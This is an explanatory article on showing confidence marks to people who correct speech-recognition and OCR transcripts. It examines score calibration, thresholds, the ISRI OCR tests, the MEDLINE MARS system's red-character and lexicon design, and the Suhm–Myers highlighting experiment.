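# Marking doubtful words for people who correct speech-recognition and OCR transcripts

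## How recognisers score their own words and how the scores are shown

Speech recognition software turns speech into text, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns images of pages into text. Both make mistakes, so when the text matters, a person corrects it. To help, the software estimates how likely each word or character is to be right. This estimate, usually a number between 0 and 1, is the *confidence score*. Since the 1990s, designers have shown it to correctors by shading, underlining or colouring the doubtful words. Any such visible sign is a *confidence marking*. The markings are meant to help correctors work faster and miss fewer errors. Whether they do depends on how good the scores are and on how correctors treat unmarked words.

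### What a corrector does

Correcting a transcript involves finding the errors and repairing them. The corrector compares the transcript with its source, which is the audio for a recording or the page image for a scan. People who have just dictated a paragraph often have only their memory of what they said.

Recognition errors can be hard to find because many of them are real words. Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, point out that a speech recogniser's errors are all valid words, so a spelling checker will not catch them. OCR produces some obvious non-words, but Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection*, cite an estimate that about 59% of OCR errors are also real words, such as "post" where the page has "cost".

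Suppose a speaker says "please ask the nurse to call me back on Monday" and the recogniser outputs "please ask the nurse to call back on a Sunday". "Sunday" is a *substitution*, one word in place of another. The extra "a" is an *insertion*, and the lost "me" is a *deletion*. The word error rate (WER) adds up the three kinds and divides by the number of words in the correct text:

WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) / words in the correct text = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%

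A recogniser's word error rate can exceed 100% if it inserts enough extra words, because the number of errors is divided by the number of words in the correct text. OCR researchers compute the same ratio over characters.

### Where the scores come from

Older speech recognisers use hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. They keep many candidate sentences and give each a probability based on how well it matches the sound and how likely its words are to follow one another. A word's score is its *posterior probability*, the sum of the probabilities of all the candidates that have that word in that place.

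Mangu, Brill and Stolcke give an example in *Finding consensus in speech recognition* where the correct text is "I'm doing fine". The most likely candidate, with a probability of 0.16, is "I do inside", in which every word is wrong. Seven of the ten best candidates have "doing" in the second position, and their probabilities add up to 0.49, against 0.29 for "do". Choosing the highest-scoring word in each position gives "by doing fine", which has one error. These three words score 0.45, 0.49 and 0.28, so an interface that marked every word below 0.4 would mark the correct word "fine" and leave the wrong word "by" unmarked.

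Mangu and colleagues arrange such competitors in a *confusion network*, a row of clusters with one cluster for each place in the sentence. The probabilities in a cluster sum to 1. For the end of the nurse sentence a network might look like this (the numbers are invented):

- "call" 0.93, "called" 0.07
- no word 0.58, "me" 0.37, "be" 0.05
- "back" 0.90, "bat" 0.10
- "on" 0.95, "in" 0.05
- "a" 0.51, no word 0.49
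- "Sunday" 0.55, "Monday" 0.43, "someday" 0.02

Taking the most likely entry in each cluster gives "call back on a Sunday", and the two wrong words have the two lowest scores. The "no word" entries represent candidate sentences that have no word in that position.

These posteriors help predict which words are right. Mangu and colleagues tested them on recorded telephone conversations, where their best transcripts still had a WER of 37.3%. A word with no competitor in its cluster was right 97% of the time, and the higher-scoring word in a two-word cluster was right 90% of the time. Each of these two kinds of cluster made up a quarter of all clusters. When the top two words had close scores, picking the higher was hardly better than picking at random. The posteriors also tended to be too high, because the recogniser sums over only some of the possible sentences. A common remedy is a second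 statistical model that converts them into more accurate probabilities.

Current recognisers are mostly *end-to-end* models, in which neural networks trained as one system go from sound to text. They write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and the *softmax* function turns the raw scores into probabilities:

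probability of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with raw scores of 4, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Real vocabularies are much larger. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) trained a recogniser with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

A corrector sees words, so the software has to combine token scores into word scores, and the method it uses affects which words get marked. For a word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.50, the mean is 0.725, the minimum 0.50 and the product 0.475. If the interface marks words below 0.7, the minimum and the product mark this word and the mean does not. Jia and Van hamme use the mean. Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) compared all three in *Pisets*, a transcription system for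 Russian lectures and interviews. They found that the minimum and the product (which they compute as a sum of logarithms) worked about equally well and both beat the mean.

Softmax scores have two known biases. Wrong words often get high scores, so an interface leaves those errors unmarked. The less familiar bias is that correct words can get low scores. The recogniser chooses the sentence with the best total score, so a chosen token may have ranked only second or third at its own step. Jia and Van hamme show that a token of rank r cannot have a probability above 1/r. A correct word can therefore score below 0.5 and be marked as doubtful. Several research groups now replace the raw softmax score with the output of a small extra network trained on examples of right and wrong words. Commercial services' methods are harder to know. Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024), who built the *ConFides* interface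 for intelligence analysts on Amazon's transcription service, note that Amazon does not disclose how it calculates its scores.

OCR engines usually score each character, and many also score words or lines. LEADTOOLS's *OCR Confidence Reporting*, the documentation of a commercial toolkit, describes a character score from 0 to 100 and recommends treating anything below 64 as suspicious. That threshold does not carry over to other products, because the same score from two engines may mean quite different chances of error. Hemmer and colleagues ran six OCR engines on the same scanned forms and measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual share of right answers. It ranged from 2.5 percentage points for Google's engine to 22.6 for the open-source PaddleOCR.

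### Words that are missing

A recogniser scores only the words it outputs, so a word it leaves out (a deletion) gets no confidence score. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021) note in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence with Deletion Prediction* that word scores cover substitutions and insertions but not deletions. Most evaluations leave deletions out. When Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested the scores of nine recognisers in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, they had to set aside 7,489 missing words. The lack of a score is a problem for correctors because missing words are also easy to overlook when reading.

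Some methods can still flag places where the recogniser may have missed a word. A confusion network holds a score for "no word", 0.58 in the nurse example, and Vertanen and Kristensson used such scores to show possible deletions as gaps in the line. For end-to-end models, researchers train a separate predictor. Ragni, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimated confidence for deleted words as well as recognised ones. They had in mind languages with little training data, where deletions are common. Qiu and colleagues predict how many words are missing between each pair of adjacent recognised words.

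The warning about a missing word can also appear on a neighbouring word. In one of the researchers' examples, the recogniser dropped the street name "upsal" and wrote "absolut" for the next word, "at". A confidence model trained on words alone gave "absolut" a score of 0.62. A model that had also learned to predict missing words, and whether the whole utterance was right, gave it 0.24. A corrector who stops at "absolut" may notice the gap beside it. The researchers picked this single example as an illustration, so it shows only that the effect can occur.

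### From scores to marks

The designer picks a *threshold*, and the interface marks every word that scores below it. Each error is then either a *marked error* or an *unmarked error*, and a mark on a correct word is a *false mark*. Two ratios describe how good the marks are: *recall*, the share of all errors that are marked, and *precision*, the share of marked words that are errors.

All the numbers in the table are invented. They describe a transcript of 1,000 words, 80 of which are wrong. The strict threshold marks only words with very low confidence scores, and the loose one marks every word that doesn't have a high score.

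| | Strict (mark below 0.5) | Loose (mark below 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Words marked | 40 | 150 |
| Marked errors | 28 | 60 |
| False marks | 12 | 90 |
| Unmarked errors | 52 | 20 |
| Recall of the marks | 28/80 = 35% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Precision of the marks | 28/40 = 70% | 60/150 = 40% |

Under the strict threshold most marked words are wrong, but so are 52 of the 960 unmarked words, about one in 18. Under the loose threshold only about one unmarked word in 42 is wrong, but 90 correct words are marked. Better scores would reduce both the share of marked words that are correct and the share of unmarked words that are wrong, whereas moving the threshold generally reduces one and increases the other. The amounts of marking in the table are realistic, since in the user study by Kuhn and colleagues a balanced threshold marked about 4% of the words and a high one 13 to 21%.

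Counting deletions lowers recall. If the recogniser had also dropped 20 words, the true number of errors would be 100, and recall would fall to 28% and 60%. Published recall figures often leave deletions out, which makes them too favourable for someone who has to deliver a complete transcript.

Interfaces mark doubtful words in several ways. Ha and colleagues list earlier speech interfaces that varied the size, colour or opacity of the letters, or underlined them. Their own system underlines each word with an opacity that depends on its score, and shows the score when the mouse rests on the word. Kuhn and colleagues used a wavy red line like a spelling checker's, with no gradations. Graded marks can still have a threshold in practice, because the faintest ones are hard to see. In Vertanen and Kristensson's interface, the underline was almost invisible for words that scored above 0.9, so those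 words were effectively unmarked.

OCR software often puts the warning into the text itself. LEADTOOLS can insert a character sequence of the user's choice before each suspicious character or word, or colour it instead. A *reject marker*, by contrast, replaces a character that the engine did not recognise at all. How OCR Works' *The Accuracy of OCR Software* gives the example "a~~le" for "apple", with tildes as the markers. A reject marker is hard to miss and can't be mistaken for the right character, but the corrector loses the engine's best guess, which may well have been correct.

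### What the studies measure

The simplest measure is time, which should be split into time spent finding errors and time spent repairing them. Finding includes reading, comparing and deciding, while repair includes typing, re-speaking or choosing from a list. Marks can only speed up repair indirectly, so when a study reports just the total, a slow repair method can hide a real gain in finding. Vertanen and Kristensson dealt with this by having the software repair each error as soon as the participant clicked on it.

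Accuracy is usually measured as the *correction rate*, the share of the recogniser's errors that the person finds and corrects. Some studies instead report the fall in word error rate (WER), which also counts any correct words the person makes wrong. It is reasonable to check for this, since a false mark may tempt someone to change a correct word.

The overall correction rate has a serious weakness as a test of marking. Take the strict column of the table again, with 28 marked and 52 unmarked errors, and suppose that people reading plain text correct 80% of each group, or 64 errors in all. Now the marks go on. The readers correct 26 of the 28 marked errors (93%), but they skim the rest and correct only 38 of the 52 unmarked ones (73%). The total is still 64. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the marks had no effect, when they had changed what people read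 and which errors survived. In general

overall correction rate = recall × rate for marked errors + (1 − recall) × rate for unmarked errors

so marks raise the total only if recall times the gain on marked errors exceeds (1 − recall) times the loss on unmarked ones. With a recall of 35%, a loss of 7 percentage points on the unmarked errors is enough to cancel a gain of 13 on the marked ones. A looser threshold shifts the weights in favour of the marks, but the rates may shift too, because people who meet many false marks may stop paying attention to them.

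Vertanen and Kristensson found a split of this kind in dictated text, although the loss on unmarked errors was not statistically significant. They also sorted the errors in the plain-text condition by score, even though participants saw no marks there, so that they could compare errors with similar scores across the two conditions. Comparing marked with unmarked errors within the same text would have mixed the effect of marking with any difference in how easy low-scoring and high-scoring errors are to spot.

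## Marked characters in scanned text: the ISRI tests and the MEDLINE system

Between 1995 and 2002, two American institutions published figures on how useful marks are to people who correct scanned text. The Information Science Research Institute (ISRI) at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, calculated how many errors an editor could fix by checking only the marked characters. The US National Library of Medicine gave its operators marked text every working day and recorded their output. None of this work compared people who had marks with people who had none, so it is better evidence of how well the marks locate errors than of how they affect the people correcting them.

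### What the marks could save an editor

Each year, ISRI tested OCR systems submitted by companies and laboratories. *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) covers eight systems that read more than 1,500 pages of business letters, scientific documents, magazines and newspapers. To get a correct text for comparison, ISRI had typists independently enter every passage four times, then reconciled the versions using a program that found the differences. ISRI counted errors by character, so an accuracy of 99% means one insertion, deletion or substitution per hundred characters.

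The systems could print reject markers, which ISRI calls *reject characters*, or put a *suspect marker* in front of a character that they had little confidence in. Rice and colleagues give this example, with a tilde for each reject character and a caret as the suspect marker:

`This sentenc~ conta^lns reject charact~rs an^d suspect markars.`

The two tildes and the "l" in "contains" are marked errors. The second "a" in "markars" is an unmarked error, and the "d" in "and" is a false mark. The sentence therefore has four errors and four marks. Three of the marks are on errors, so recall and precision are both 75%.

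*Marked character efficiency* is ISRI's measure of how useful such marks are. Rice and colleagues drew curves showing how the accuracy of the text rises as an editor checks more marked characters and corrects the errors among them. The editor starts with the reject characters, then checks the suspect characters from most to least doubtful. The editor could correct 20% to 45% of all errors by inspecting only 0.5% of the text.

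A page of 2,000 characters at 99% accuracy has 20 errors. The editor inspects 10 characters and corrects 4 to 9 errors, which raises the accuracy to between 99.2% and 99.45%. That is an excellent result for inspecting so few characters, but more than half of the errors (11 to 16) remain.

To find the remaining errors, an editor has to check less doubtful characters, and more and more of the marks are false, just as when the threshold is loosened. In an invented example, the first ten checks find 7 errors, the next ten find 3 and the next twenty find 2, so the rate falls from seven errors per ten checks to one. The curves flatten because of this falling rate, and they stop short of 100% because some errors aren't marked at any level of doubt.

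The calculation assumes an editor who corrects every marked error and looks at nothing else. No people took part in the test; a computer compared the output with the correct text and counted the errors. Real editors could do worse than the curve if they miss a marked error, which is easy to do when an "l" has replaced an "i". They could also do better, because they normally read the word around a marked character and may notice an unmarked error nearby.

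The 20 to 45% figure also depends on fairly clean text. Inspecting 0.5% of the page means ten checks, which can fix roughly ten errors at most. If the same page were only 95% accurate, it would have 100 errors, and ten checks could fix no more than about a tenth of them. OCR errors are concentrated on bad pages like this. In most of ISRI's samples, the worst fifth of the pages contained 50 to 60% of the errors, and in the scientific documents it contained 70 to 80%. An editor therefore can't learn much from a collection-wide average about the pages that need the most correction.

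### Red characters at the National Library of Medicine

MEDLINE is the National Library of Medicine's database of articles in biomedical journals. Until the mid-1990s, contractors typed its records. Thoma (2001), in *Automating the production of bibliographic records for MEDLINE*, recounts that the library lost these contracts in 1996 after a federal government shutdown, and that MEDLINE then fell behind by 30,000 to 40,000 citations a month. In response, the library's engineers built the Medical Article Records System (MARS). In its first version, an OCR system read each article's abstract from a scanned page and people typed the other fields. After some expansion, it produced more than 600 records a day.

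MARS directed an operator's attention in two ways. Two people typed each manual field separately, and a program highlighted the places where their versions differed. This check missed an error only if both typists made it. The abstract existed in only one version, so its highlights depended on the OCR system's confidence scores. The system scored each character from 1 to 9, and every character below 9 appeared in red. Thoma describes a screen with the page image alongside the recognised text. The operator, whose job the library called "reconciling", pressed the tab key to jump from one red character to the next.

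It is not clear how carefully operators read the unmarked words. *Text Verification in an Automated System for the Extraction of Bibliographic Data* (Thoma, Ford and colleagues, 2002) says the workstation must present all the text for checking. But *Approximate String Matching Algorithms for Limited-Vocabulary OCR Output Correction* (Lasko and Hauser) says of the same system that words whose characters were all rated 9 "are assumed correct and are not processed further". An operator who skipped those words would have left every unmarked error in the record.

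The library had partly protected itself against this by choosing an OCR system that seldom gave a wrong character a high score. This choice also produced a very large number of false marks. Thoma found that over 90% of the words with red characters were correct, so the precision of the marks was below 10%. In production, about 14% of the words presented for checking had at least one red character. An abstract of 200 words would therefore contain about 28 marked words, of which at most two or three would be wrong. Thoma shows a piece of an abstract with 20 red characters and no errors.

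### A lexicon that removed marks

The engineers could not change the commercial OCR software, so they wrote a program to adjust its scores before the operator saw them. The program looked up each marked word from the title and abstract in a lexicon of medical and general vocabulary. If the lexicon contained the word, the program raised the scores of all its characters to 9, which removed the red marking.

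A misread word can also be in the lexicon, in which case it would wrongly lose its mark. If the software reads the "cl" in "close" as a "d", for example, the result is "dose", a valid medical word. To find out how often this would happen, the engineers compared each of 5,692 marked words from journals that MARS had already processed with the word in the finished record. They called the share of correct words that lost their marks the lexicon's "benefit" and the share of wrong words that lost their marks its "cost".

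A large lexicon with no restrictions had a benefit of over 90% and a cost of over 60%. The cost is close to the 59% of OCR errors that are real words in the estimate cited by Hemmer and colleagues. The engineers decided that it was more important to keep the cost low than to remove as many marks as possible, and they adopted a smaller lexicon with these rules:

- Words of fewer than four characters, and words without any letters, keep their marks.
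- Words of four or five characters keep their marks if any character scores below 7.
- All other marked words lose their marks if the lexicon contains them.

The rules probably treat short words differently because a single misread letter often turns one short word into another, but rarely does so with a long one. "Dose" keeps its mark if the "d" scored 4 and loses it if the "d" scored 8. Long words do not have this protection. If the software read "abduction" as "adduction" and the lexicon contained "adduction", the mark would disappear however low the wrong letter scored.

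In the test, these rules removed the marks from 46% of the correct words and 0.4% of the wrong ones. The table applies the test results to 1,000 words of text, 140 of them marked. It uses exact values of 90% for the share of marked words that are correct, 90% for the large lexicon's benefit and 60% for its cost, all of which are assumptions.

| | No lexicon | Large lexicon, no restrictions | Adopted rules |
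|---|---|---|---|
| Words still marked | 140 | about 18 | about 82 |
| False marks | 126 | about 13 | about 68 |
| Errors still marked | 14 | 5 or 6 | 14 |
| Errors that lost their mark | 0 | 8 or 9 | 0.06 |
| Precision of the marks | 10% | about 31% | about 17% |

The large lexicon would have left far fewer marks on the operators' screens, but it would also have removed the marks from more than half of the errors that the OCR system had correctly flagged. The adopted rules remove almost none of those correct marks, but five in six of the remaining marks are false.

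In production, the lexicon reduced the number of marked words somewhat more than the table predicts. *Lexicon Assistance Reduces Manual Verification of OCR Output* (Hauser, Browne and colleagues, 1998) reports that after about six months the lexicon was cutting the number of words that operators had to verify by over 50%. Thoma gives averages of about 14% of words before and 6.5% after. A second version of MARS, which extracted more fields automatically, started with fewer marked words. The same rules reduced them from about 7.5% to 4.3% of the words in abstracts, and a larger lexicon reduced them further to 3.5%. The engineers built the larger lexicon partly from words that had appeared at least 50 times in corrected abstracts. They added less frequent words only if they also appeared in medical or general dictionaries.

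Operators had less than half as many marked words to check, yet the production rate rose by only about 4%. Thoma and Ford report in *Automated data entry system* that operators spent 388 seconds checking each record in the first version of MARS. If the 4% came entirely from faster checking, the lexicon saved about 15 seconds per record. A 200-word abstract would have had 15 fewer marks, so a rough estimate is one second per false mark. The length of the abstract is a guess, and the 388 seconds may come from a different period than the 4%, but a second is plausible for glancing at a word and pressing the tab key.

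The 4% comes from a before-and-after comparison, made while the engineers were improving the system in several ways at once. They credit another 4% to programmed keys for typing accented letters. A gain this small could easily have come partly from practice or from easier journals.

### Whether real errors got through

Some errors were almost certainly newly hidden, but the test results imply at most one in about 18,000 words, or one in 90 abstracts of 200 words. There are three reasons to be less confident than that figure suggests.

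The 0.4% estimate is based on very few words. If fewer than a tenth of the 5,692 test words were wrong, there were at most about 570 wrong words, and 0.4% of 570 is about two. If two more wrong words had been in the lexicon, the estimate would have doubled.

The test also took the finished MARS record as the truth. If an operator had seen a misread "dose" marked in red, found that it made sense, and moved on without checking the page image, the finished record would contain "dose", and the test would count it as a correct word whose mark the lexicon was right to remove. Operators are most likely to miss errors that are plausible real words, and these are also the errors most likely to be in a lexicon. The true figure was therefore probably higher than 0.4%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

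The first version of MARS removed more marks in production than the test results would predict. In the test, 46% of the false marks were removed and almost none of the others, which cannot reduce the total by more than 46%. In production, the total fell from 14% to 6.5%, a cut of 54%. The production text must therefore have differed from the test words, and the proportion of real errors that lost their marks may also have differed. The second version's cut of 43% is consistent with the test. Thoma does not report an audit of finished records for either version.

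Even so, the lexicon probably hid few errors compared with the number that the OCR system had never marked. Lasko and Hauser state that characters with a score of 9 were correct more than 99% of the time, but most characters score 9, so many errors could remain among them. If one in a thousand of these characters were wrong, a 200-word abstract of about 1,300 characters would contain roughly one unmarked error, far more than the one error per 90 abstracts that the lexicon hid.

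In *A Study of Style Effects on OCR Errors in the MEDLINE Database*, Garrison, Davis and colleagues (2005) tried to count the errors on unmarked characters. They compared the OCR output with the final text in more than 25,000 records, using the affiliation fields, which give the authors' institutions. Among 1.7 million matched characters they found 8,018 differences, of which 5,892 (73%) were on characters with a score of 9. If every difference were an OCR error, the marks would have covered only 27% of the errors.

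However, the figure does not reliably show how many errors the marks missed. The library's style rules required changes to punctuation, capital letters and word order, so many of the differences are edits to text that the software had read correctly. Garrison and colleagues say that they could not separate these edits from OCR errors. Their matching program also discarded words that differed from the final text in more than a quarter of their letters, and these badly garbled words probably had low scores. The effect seems to have been large. Lasko and Hauser found that characters with a score of 1 were right only about 15% of the time, compared with about 94% in the words that Garrison and colleagues matched. Both problems make unmarked errors look more common than they were. Errors that the operator missed have the opposite effect, because they remain in the final text and so do not count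 as differences.

### Affiliations that operators preferred to retype

The OCR software had the most trouble with the affiliation fields, because journals often print them in small or italic type. Lasko and Hauser report that in up to 20% of these fields, about 30% of the characters had low scores. So many characters were marked in red that operators found it most efficient to delete the field and retype it.

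They retyped these fields because there were too many errors to repair, not because the marks were less reliable. Thoma found that nearly 40% of a sample of more than 20,000 marked words from affiliations were real errors, compared with fewer than 10% of marked words in general, so a mark in an affiliation was a much better guide than a mark in an abstract. Marks help people find errors, but someone still has to correct them. Correcting a word meant moving to it, comparing it with the image and changing individual letters, and when every second or third word needs this, a practised typist is faster typing the field from scratch.

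Retyping an affiliation could introduce mistakes that were hard to catch, a disadvantage the operators may not have noticed. A second typist checked the fields that people entered at the earlier stage, but nobody typed these affiliations a second time. The software also gave every typed character the highest confidence score, so a typing mistake would not appear in red.

The engineers tried to reduce the work of correction by offering the operator a list of likely words. The program first looked for an exact match among 1,948 very common affiliation words, such as "University" and "Department". If it found none, it ranked about 43,000 words by how likely the OCR software was to misread each one as the text it had produced. On the test words, the list included the correct word 86% of the time and ranked it first 81% of the time, while 11% of the time it contained only wrong words. Garrison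 and colleagues note that operators usually typed the word themselves if it was not among the first two or three suggestions.

MARS also used the scores to help operators decide whether a text was worth correcting. The manual entry screen showed the percentage of characters in each block of text that had a score of 9. If the percentage was low, the operator could ask a supervisor to have the page scanned or recognised again. For a page like those in the worst fifth of ISRI's samples, using confidence scores this way may well be better than using them to mark hundreds of characters.

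### Showing only the doubtful characters

Thoma and colleagues objected that the usual display made the operator pick out a red character from a mass of correct text, then stop to correct each error, which broke the rhythm of looking for errors. They built an alternative that they called *isomorphic* ("having the same form"). It collects doubtful characters from many pages and shows them in groups of nine that the software has read as the same letter or digit. Each character has its own box, with its scanned image above it. In a screen full of supposed e's, an image of an "s" should be easy to spot. The operator corrects it with a click or a function key, and can call up the surrounding word or phrase in cases like "1" and "I", where the shape alone is not enough. Moving on to the next group accepts everything on the screen as correct.

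Two operators tested both displays on the titles and abstracts of 122 articles, with these times:

| | Usual display with red characters | Isomorphic display |
|---|---|---|
| First operator | 138 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Second operator | 114 minutes | 39 minutes |

The isomorphic display was about three times as fast for both of them, taking about 20 seconds per article compared with about a minute. Thoma and colleagues calculate that the library would save about seven hours of labour on a normal day's 600 records.

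A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with two operators. But the operators may have corrected the same articles twice, and Thoma and colleagues do not report which display the operators used first or how much they had practiced with either.

The more important gap is that Thoma and colleagues do not report the rate of errors left in the text for either display, although they write that they measured it. They describe the results as preliminary and make adoption of the new display conditional on further tests of both time and accuracy. Without the error rates, readers cannot tell how much of the time saved came from better presentation and how much from checking less. The isomorphic display shows only letters and digits with low scores, so an operator normally cannot correct an unmarked error, a missing word or a wrong punctuation mark unless it happens to be in the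 context that the operator calls up. The usual display shows the whole abstract, so an operator may notice such errors while moving between the red characters.

With the isomorphic display, the operator in effect works like the editor in ISRI's calculation, who checks only the marked characters. An editor who works this way cannot reduce the number of errors below the number that were unmarked. The same limit applies to systems that ask people to correct only the doubtful segments of a speech transcript.

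### The missing comparison

Neither the ISRI report nor any of these accounts of MARS includes a test in which some people corrected marked OCR text and others corrected the same text without marks. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but these publications cannot show whether marks made correctors faster or more accurate. Both displays in the 2002 test used low-confidence marks. The lexicon check comes closest to a comparison, because it changed the number of marks but not the task. Operators became slightly faster when the engineers removed marks, which fits the view that false marks waste time but is not evidence that the remaining marks saved time.

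The National Library of Medicine came to rely less on OCR for MEDLINE. By 2011, only 8% of new citations came through OCR, and publishers supplied the other 92% electronically, according to the library's *MEDLINE Data Entry by Fiscal Year*. The library still used OCR for historical documents, but its researchers began to give the marks to a program instead of a person. *Efficient Automatic OCR Word Validation Using Word Partial Format Derivation* (Chen, Misra and Thoma, 2010) describes software that treats the doubtful letters in a flagged word as unknown, generates possible replacements, and chooses the one that best fits the neighbouring words. On 400 pages, it reduced the number of wrong words from 4,667 to 1,890. The program considered only words that contained a doubtful character and were missing from the OCR engine's dictionary, so it never examined a misreading like "dose" for "close".

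## Highlighted errors in dictation: Suhm, Myers and Waibel

In the late 1990s, Suhm, Myers and Waibel had people correct dictated text with and without highlighting on the doubtful words, a comparison missing from the OCR work. The highlighting did not make the participants faster, and it may have slowed them down. Suhm and Myers (2001), in *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, concluded that highlighting of this quality "hurts overall performance". Their statistics don't support so firm a conclusion, and the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

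### Correcting by pen and voice

Suhm, Myers and Waibel mainly studied how people could repair recognition errors without a keyboard. Participants read newspaper sentences aloud, about 19 words at a time, and the recognised text appeared on a touch-sensitive screen. To correct a word, they tapped it and then repeated it, spelled it aloud, wrote it by hand on the screen or chose from a list of alternatives. Pen strokes deleted words and moved the cursor. The recogniser had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and was not trained on the participants' voices. Its word accuracy was about 75%, so a typical 19-word passage had about five errors.

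The 15 participants were students and administrative staff, most of whom had never used speech recognition. They practised for 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers told them to correct all errors as quickly as possible. Because recognition accuracy varied a lot between speakers, each participant worked in all four conditions: keyboard and mouse, repeating the words ("respeaking"), speech and pen, and speech and pen with highlighting.

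### The highlighting and the "Select Next Error" button

In the highlighting condition, words with a confidence score (a posterior probability) below 0.6 appeared in red. Suhm chose this threshold because it gave the smallest total of unmarked errors and false marks, as he explains in his dissertation, *Multimodal Interactive Error Recovery for Non-Conversational Speech User Interfaces* (1998). At 0.6, the software correctly marked or left unmarked 89% of the words.

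If the scores had been accurate probabilities, the best threshold by this criterion would have been 0.5, since a word scoring below 0.5 would be more likely to be wrong than right. The scores were probably somewhat too high, as Mangu and colleagues also found with theirs.

The criterion treats an unmarked error and a false mark as equally harmful. Suhm says this is an assumption that needs more research, and it is probably false for most correctors. Judging by the MEDLINE figures, an operator lost roughly a second on each false mark, while an unmarked error can stay in the text permanently. If unmarked errors are worse, the threshold should be higher, even though more words would be misclassified overall.

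The condition also had a "Select Next Error" button, which selected the next run of red words after the cursor or the current selection. Participants could then start repairing the passage without tapping on each word. The button appeared only in this condition, so the experiment tested the colour and the button together. If a run of red words included a correct word or left out an adjacent wrong one, the participant may have had to change the selection by hand.

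The written instructions warned participants that the highlighting would miss some errors and mark some correct words, and told them to double-check every word. This was sensible advice, but it prevented most of the possible time savings, because people who have to check every word can't skip the unmarked text.

### Whether highlighting slowed people down

Suhm and Myers measured the number of words that participants successfully corrected per minute. The right-hand column converts this into seconds per word.

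| Condition | Corrected words per minute | Seconds per corrected word |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Speech and pen | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Speech and pen, with highlighting | 4.1 | 14.6 |
| Respeaking | 2.7 | 22.2 |

Participants needed about two seconds more per word when the doubtful words were highlighted, but this difference may be due to chance. Suhm and Myers used Tukey's test, which gives the smallest difference between two conditions that counts as significant when a study compares several. That minimum was 1.2 words per minute, and the observed difference was 0.7.

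Applying the same 1.2 words per minute as a margin on either side of the observed loss of 0.7 gives a rough range for the true effect, from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 0.5. Compared with the 12.5 seconds per word without highlighting, highlighting could save about one second per word or add about eight. Tukey's test is strict because it allows for every possible pair of conditions, and the researchers had planned this comparison in advance. But a test of this pair alone, with the same error variance, would still have needed a difference of about 0.9 words per minute for statistical significance.

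In his dissertation, Suhm reports a smaller difference, 4.5 corrections per minute without highlighting and 4.0 with it. He calls it significant (p < 0.05) but does not name the test. A test that compared each participant's rates in the two conditions could have detected a smaller effect than Tukey's test, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. However, Suhm labels the 4.5 as a combined figure from the final study and an earlier six-participant pilot that had no highlighting condition, so his comparison may include people who never saw a highlighted word.

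The publications also differ in how they describe the study's design. The dissertation lists three conditions in the final study and places the respeaking condition in the pilot. *Model-based and Empirical Evaluation of Multimodal Interactive Error Correction* (Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 1999) also describes three sessions per participant. The 2001 article describes four conditions, all with the same 15 people. This discrepancy matters more for the respeaking result than for the highlighting, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact figures.

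The results in both versions suggest a slowdown and show no sign of a benefit. I would conclude only that highlighting based on confidence scores "may not expedite error correction", as the abstract of the 2001 article puts it. Suhm and Myers also mention anecdotal comments that developers of commercial dictation systems had gained nothing from highlighting, but they give no data.

### Why 89% is weaker than it sounds

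With a word accuracy of 75%, software that marked nothing would still classify about 75% of the words correctly, because it would be right about every correct word. Its score would be slightly higher because missing words lower word accuracy but are not classified. The 89% should be compared with this baseline.

The comparison is even less favourable on the text Suhm used to choose the threshold. The recogniser's word accuracy there was about 83%, so marking nothing would have classified about 83% of the words correctly. Using the scores raised that by only about 6 percentage points, or by 4 if the classification accuracy was 87%, as he says elsewhere in the dissertation.

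The overall percentage also leaves open what kind of mistakes the highlighting made, because Suhm reports only the sum of unmarked errors and false marks. Suppose that a text has 1,000 words, of which 170 are wrong, and that the software misclassifies 110. These are three of the ways in which the 110 could divide:

| Unmarked errors | False marks | Words marked | Recall of the marks | Precision of the marks |
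|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0 | 60 | 35% | 100% |
| 55 | 55 | 170 | 68% | 68% |
| 0 | 110 | 280 | 100% | 61% |

All three rows have a classification accuracy of 89%. The first and last rows are extremes, and the real highlighting was presumably between them. At that accuracy, the highlighting was wrong on about two words in each 19-word passage.

Suhm concludes that highlighting needs a classification accuracy of more than 90% to be useful. The experiment can't establish this threshold because it tested only one level of accuracy. He described a comparison with perfect highlighting, in which the software would use the true text to mark every wrong word and no others. That would have shown how much highlighting could help at best, but he reports no such condition or result. The 2001 article says that perfect detection would increase correction speed, which is plausible but remains a prediction.

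### How slow repair hides the time spent finding errors

The 12.5 seconds per word include both finding and repairing an error, and marks directly shorten only the search. Suhm and Myers provide a model of correction time that helps to show how small a part the search may have been:

time per attempt = overhead + (processing factor × input time)

time per corrected word = time per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

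The overhead covers finding and selecting the error, deciding how to repair it, and getting ready to write or speak. The processing factor accounts for a slow recogniser and equals 1 if the result appears as soon as the user finishes. The table applies the model to the values Suhm and Myers measured for nine of their participants.

| Repair method | Overhead (seconds) | Input and processing (seconds) | Attempts that succeed | Seconds per corrected word |
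|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 2.6 | 3.5 | 84% | 7.3 |
| Spelling aloud | 4.3 | 3.5 | 80% | 9.7 |
| Handwriting | 3.5 | 4.3 | 71% | 11.0 |
| Respeaking | 5.4 | 3.3 | 36% | 24.2 |

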